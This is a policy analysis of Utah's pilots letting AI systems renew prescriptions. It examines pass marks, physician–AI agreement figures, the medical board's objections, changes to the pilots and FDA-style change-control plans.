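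The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", so the AI stays under closer review until it passes. The state doesn't specify in its summary whether Legion could try again on the next 250 requests. Unless Utah counted every attempt, a system with a true rate of 97 per cent would have about a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries.

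### Doctronic's early results

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases.

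The AI passed the remaining 28 per cent of requests to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 91 per cent figure would be uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way if physicians had reviewed 200 recommended renewals, and by about 8 if they had reviewed only 50.

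Doctronic had no pass mark to meet, but its results show how much a pass mark depends on the definition of agreement. The table compares those results with Legion's 98 per cent and the 95 per cent Utah has since adopted for some newer pilots.

| What counts as agreement | Result | At least 95% | Over 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first physician accepts the renewal | 91% | Fail | Fail |
| Either of two physicians accepts the renewal | 97% | Pass | Fail |
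| The first physician accepts the AI's decision, including escalations | 85% | Fail | Fail |

The 85 per cent comes from combining the two kinds of decision:

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85

This definition counts an unnecessary escalation to a physician the same as an unsafe renewal, so it is a poor measure of safety. But if only renewals count, a company can raise its score by escalating every slightly difficult case. The best approach would be to measure the two separately, with a strict pass mark for renewals and a looser limit on unnecessary escalations.

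Counting either physician's approval also favors agreement, because a second physician checked only the cases that the first had questioned. The second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse.

### When physicians disagree with each other

The same figures give a rough idea of how often physicians disagree with each other. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second also questioned three of those. If the second physician had reviewed all 100 and questioned nine, including those three, each physician would have questioned six renewals that the other accepted. They would then have disagreed with each other in 12 cases, while each would have disagreed with the AI in nine.

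This is consistent with *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, in which officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

Some of the objections were probably about real problems, however. The second physician questioned about a third of the cases that the first had questioned, compared with the 9 per cent or so expected if physicians objected at random. The first physician's request for more information may have influenced the second, but the gap suggests that some renewals were more doubtful than others.

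Disagreement between physicians also makes a fixed mark such as 98 per cent hard to interpret. If two good physicians would agree on only 95 per cent of psychiatric renewals, an AI as good as either of them would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing Legion's first test. Physicians may agree more often on Legion's renewals, because its list of drugs is short and the patients should be stable. Officials should measure how often physicians agree before choosing the pass mark.

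In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now asks companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, beside a measured rate of disagreement among humans alone. A pass mark could use the same comparison. For example, the AI could pass if physicians question its renewals at most 1 percentage point more often than they question other physicians' renewals. To make the comparison fair, the office could mix the two sets of renewals and not tell reviewers who made each decision.

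The results also depend on who reviews the renewals, and Doctronic's own physicians produced the early figures. Suppose physicians ought to question 3 per cent of a system's renewals, but the company's reviewers accept half of these. The chance of meeting Legion's 98 per cent mark would rise from 13 to about 68 per cent. Nobody would have to falsify a record, since many of these cases are matters of judgement. The AI office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data.

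### Agreement and patient safety

Agreement with a physician is a surrogate endpoint for patients' health, and a weak one here because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has recently developed a stomach ulcer. If the AI doesn't ask about ulcers and the patient doesn't mention it, both the AI and the physician may approve a dangerous renewal, which would count as agreement. The office could look for such cases by comparing a sample of renewals with patients' full health records, or by calling patients a few months later.

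The office also counts harm directly. After about three months, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out a rate that would matter in a large programme. If nobody comes to serious harm in 250 independent cases, the highest rate p that is still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

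(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1.2 per cent. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 cases without any serious harm. It would also have to find the harm, and patients may not connect a fall or a bleed with a prescription that an AI renewed.

In phase one, an absence of harm is also weak evidence that the AI alone is safe, because a physician could stop any bad renewal before the patient received it. The cases that physicians questioned are more informative. Doctronic rated the risk in these cases on a published scale, and none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". An independent rating would be better.

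Once physicians review only a sample, they will miss most rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and they check 100 in a month, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous one that month.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's service, which had been running for over three months. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient's condition may have changed.

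Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that other medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. It promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to phase two, and said officials could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

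The physician reviews were a good reason not to suspend the pilot at once. But the promise about benchmarks was hard to rely on because the agreement contained no numbers, so the board couldn't know what result would lead officials to cancel. If the agreement had required the first physician to accept at least 95 per cent of renewals, the 91 per cent published in May would have kept Doctronic in phase one, whatever the board or the office thought of the company.

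Public Citizen (2026), a national consumer advocacy group, objected that in pilots like this one, human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributed the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Physicians and Doctronic both have a financial interest in who may prescribe, but those interests don't determine whether an AI can safely renew a blood thinner.

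The pilot also has political support. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law that allows these agreements, praised the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The AI office's mission includes fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. Its director, Zach Boyd, signed the original agreement and was still in charge in October, so it is still unclear whether the pilot could survive the loss of its main supporters.

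### Changes during the pilot

Although the office refused to suspend the pilot, it soon proposed changes that addressed some of the board's concerns. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a telehealth appointment. A full record could reveal a failing kidney or a recent pregnancy that a list of past prescriptions would not. But by one estimate, about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude some of the people who would benefit most. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept a free appointment, and ask those who refuse why.

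The office defended this choice by noting that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a full record. It conceded that the comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist usually meets the patient, and missing information matters most in the long-term conditions that Doctronic treats.

The office's stricter proposals included removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list and having the AI ask patients on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding before every refill. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it could not be held liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. By October, Doctronic had dropped flecainide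 and butalbital, a headache drug.

The most important change is that each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, so the AI could have started renewing blood thinners without prior review after handling mostly allergy and blood pressure drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* already described a separate count for each class of medicine at the January launch, so officials probably didn't make the change in response to the results.

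Most of these changes make the test harder to pass. There is little danger in tightening a test partway through, but more in loosening one. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10 per cent of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires them to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. If the office agreed to this reduction, it should explain why. The agreement lets the office's director amend Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the officials who supervise the pilot can also relax its terms. A better rule would let them tighten the test at any time but require a public explanation and a fresh sample of cases before they loosen it.

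### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026, Utah announced more medical AI pilots and a role for outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The AI office now meets regularly with a working group from the medical board and has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

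In one of the new pilots, Nolla Health's system goes beyond renewals and can issue a first prescription for mild or moderate acne, though only for treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. August AI, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will plan pelvic floor therapy, had not started by early October.

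The office requires pilots like Nolla's to show at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases before a company can apply for lighter review. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should always make the system halt or hand over to a human. Without this separate limit, a system could reach 95 per cent agreement despite a few dangerous errors. Even so, a system that misses a hard stop once in 1,000 cases would have about a 61 per cent chance of missing none in 500 cases.

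The 95 per cent mark is lower than Legion's, although starting a treatment is usually harder than renewing one. A lower mark could be reasonable because the risk from an acne cream is small and physicians may disagree more about which one to choose. But Nolla had already reported agreement above 96 per cent, and a system with a true rate of 96 per cent would pass about 89 per cent of the time over 500 cases. The test may therefore mostly confirm what the company already believed. The office should explain how it chose the figure.

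These newer pilots also require the company to report within 24 hours if a patient suffers a severe adverse event or a critical system fails. The AI then immediately and automatically loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every case, but the rest of the pilot stays in place.

### Less supervision without permanence

Utah's pass marks determine only how closely humans supervise the AI, not whether the permission becomes permanent. Legion could exceed 99 per cent on every test and still lose its permission when the term ended. A permanent change requires a new law or a new rule from the agency in charge. By the end of the eleventh month, a company must report on the pilot's safety and benefits, and it may ask for an extension or a change in the law. Legislators don't have to act on that request or on the AI office's yearly recommendations, whatever the pilot's results.

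Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so its first term ended in October 2026. The service did not open until January, more than two months into the term, and in July a physician was still reviewing every prescription renewal. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the sandbox rules now permit two. In late October, the office's FAQ page still listed any continuation as the office's decision, with no statement of whether it had granted one. If the office does nothing, the ordinary rules apply again.

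If a pilot has spent most of its term in phase one, officials would have to base an extension mainly on how the AI performs under full supervision. They would know little about how it performs when nobody checks a prescription first, which is the arrangement the company wants to make permanent. A 12-month term that started with the first patient would have given them more evidence.

There is even less evidence of benefit. In its three-month update, the AI office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits and had postponed most measurements of them until it knew more about safety. Its May memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The office could test whether AI renewals help by offering the service first to a random half of interested patients and comparing how reliably the two groups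 take their medicines after six months.

The state also hasn't decided what permanent permission would look like. Its slides for the medical board listed several possible models, including one where AI always works under a physician and one where it earns something like a medical licence after a "digital residency". The right pass mark depends on this choice, since an AI that works alone needs much stronger evidence than one whose decisions a physician can reverse. Utah could still set a pass mark for either model before the final results arrive. Any law would need the legislature's approval, but the office could, for example, commit to recommending one only if independent physicians question the AI's renewals no more often than renewals by humans, and if patients take their medicines more reliably.

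### Models that change after passing

Even a careful test applies only to the version of the system tested. Doctronic is expected to keep improving its AI under its agreement, but the agreement doesn't specify which updates would return the system to full physician review. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

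Such changes are likely. After the early results showed that the AI was often too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Suppose it does this, and the AI now renews 84 of every 100 requests instead of 72. Physicians would accept eight of the 12 extra renewals and question four. Agreement on renewals would fall from 91 to about 88 per cent, even though the company had made the change to fix a real fault. (These figures for the tuned system are invented.)

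The FDA has a procedure for this problem, called a predetermined change control plan. Normally, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device must apply to the agency again before selling the new version. The law that reformed accelerated approval in December 2022 also allowed companies to skip this step for changes that the FDA has approved in advance.

The company submits the plan for review with its application for the device. The plan describes the specific changes the company expects to make, such as retraining a model on new data. For each change, it sets out how the company will build and test the new version and what performance the version must reach. It also assesses the risks and explains how the company will control them. The company can release a new version without another application, provided the version passes and the change falls within the plan.

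A change plan is a test for each update, agreed before anyone knows how the update will perform. Its main weakness is that the company usually runs the tests itself, although the FDA can inspect the records. The FDA told the Inquirer in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought its permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot also raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah can't waive federal law, but it could write a similar change plan into its own agreements.

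For a minor update, the new version could first decide 1,000 stored cases that physicians had already judged and that the company had not used for training. It would have to match the old version without missing any hard stops. Stored cases can't show whether the new version asks patients the right questions, because the old version conducted those interviews, so physicians would also need to review the new version's first few hundred live renewals before they reached a pharmacy. A larger change, such as adding the injectable diabetes drugs that Doctronic hopes to offer, would return the system to phase one for those drugs. If the company released an update without following the plan, its permission to issue renewals without prior review would end that day.
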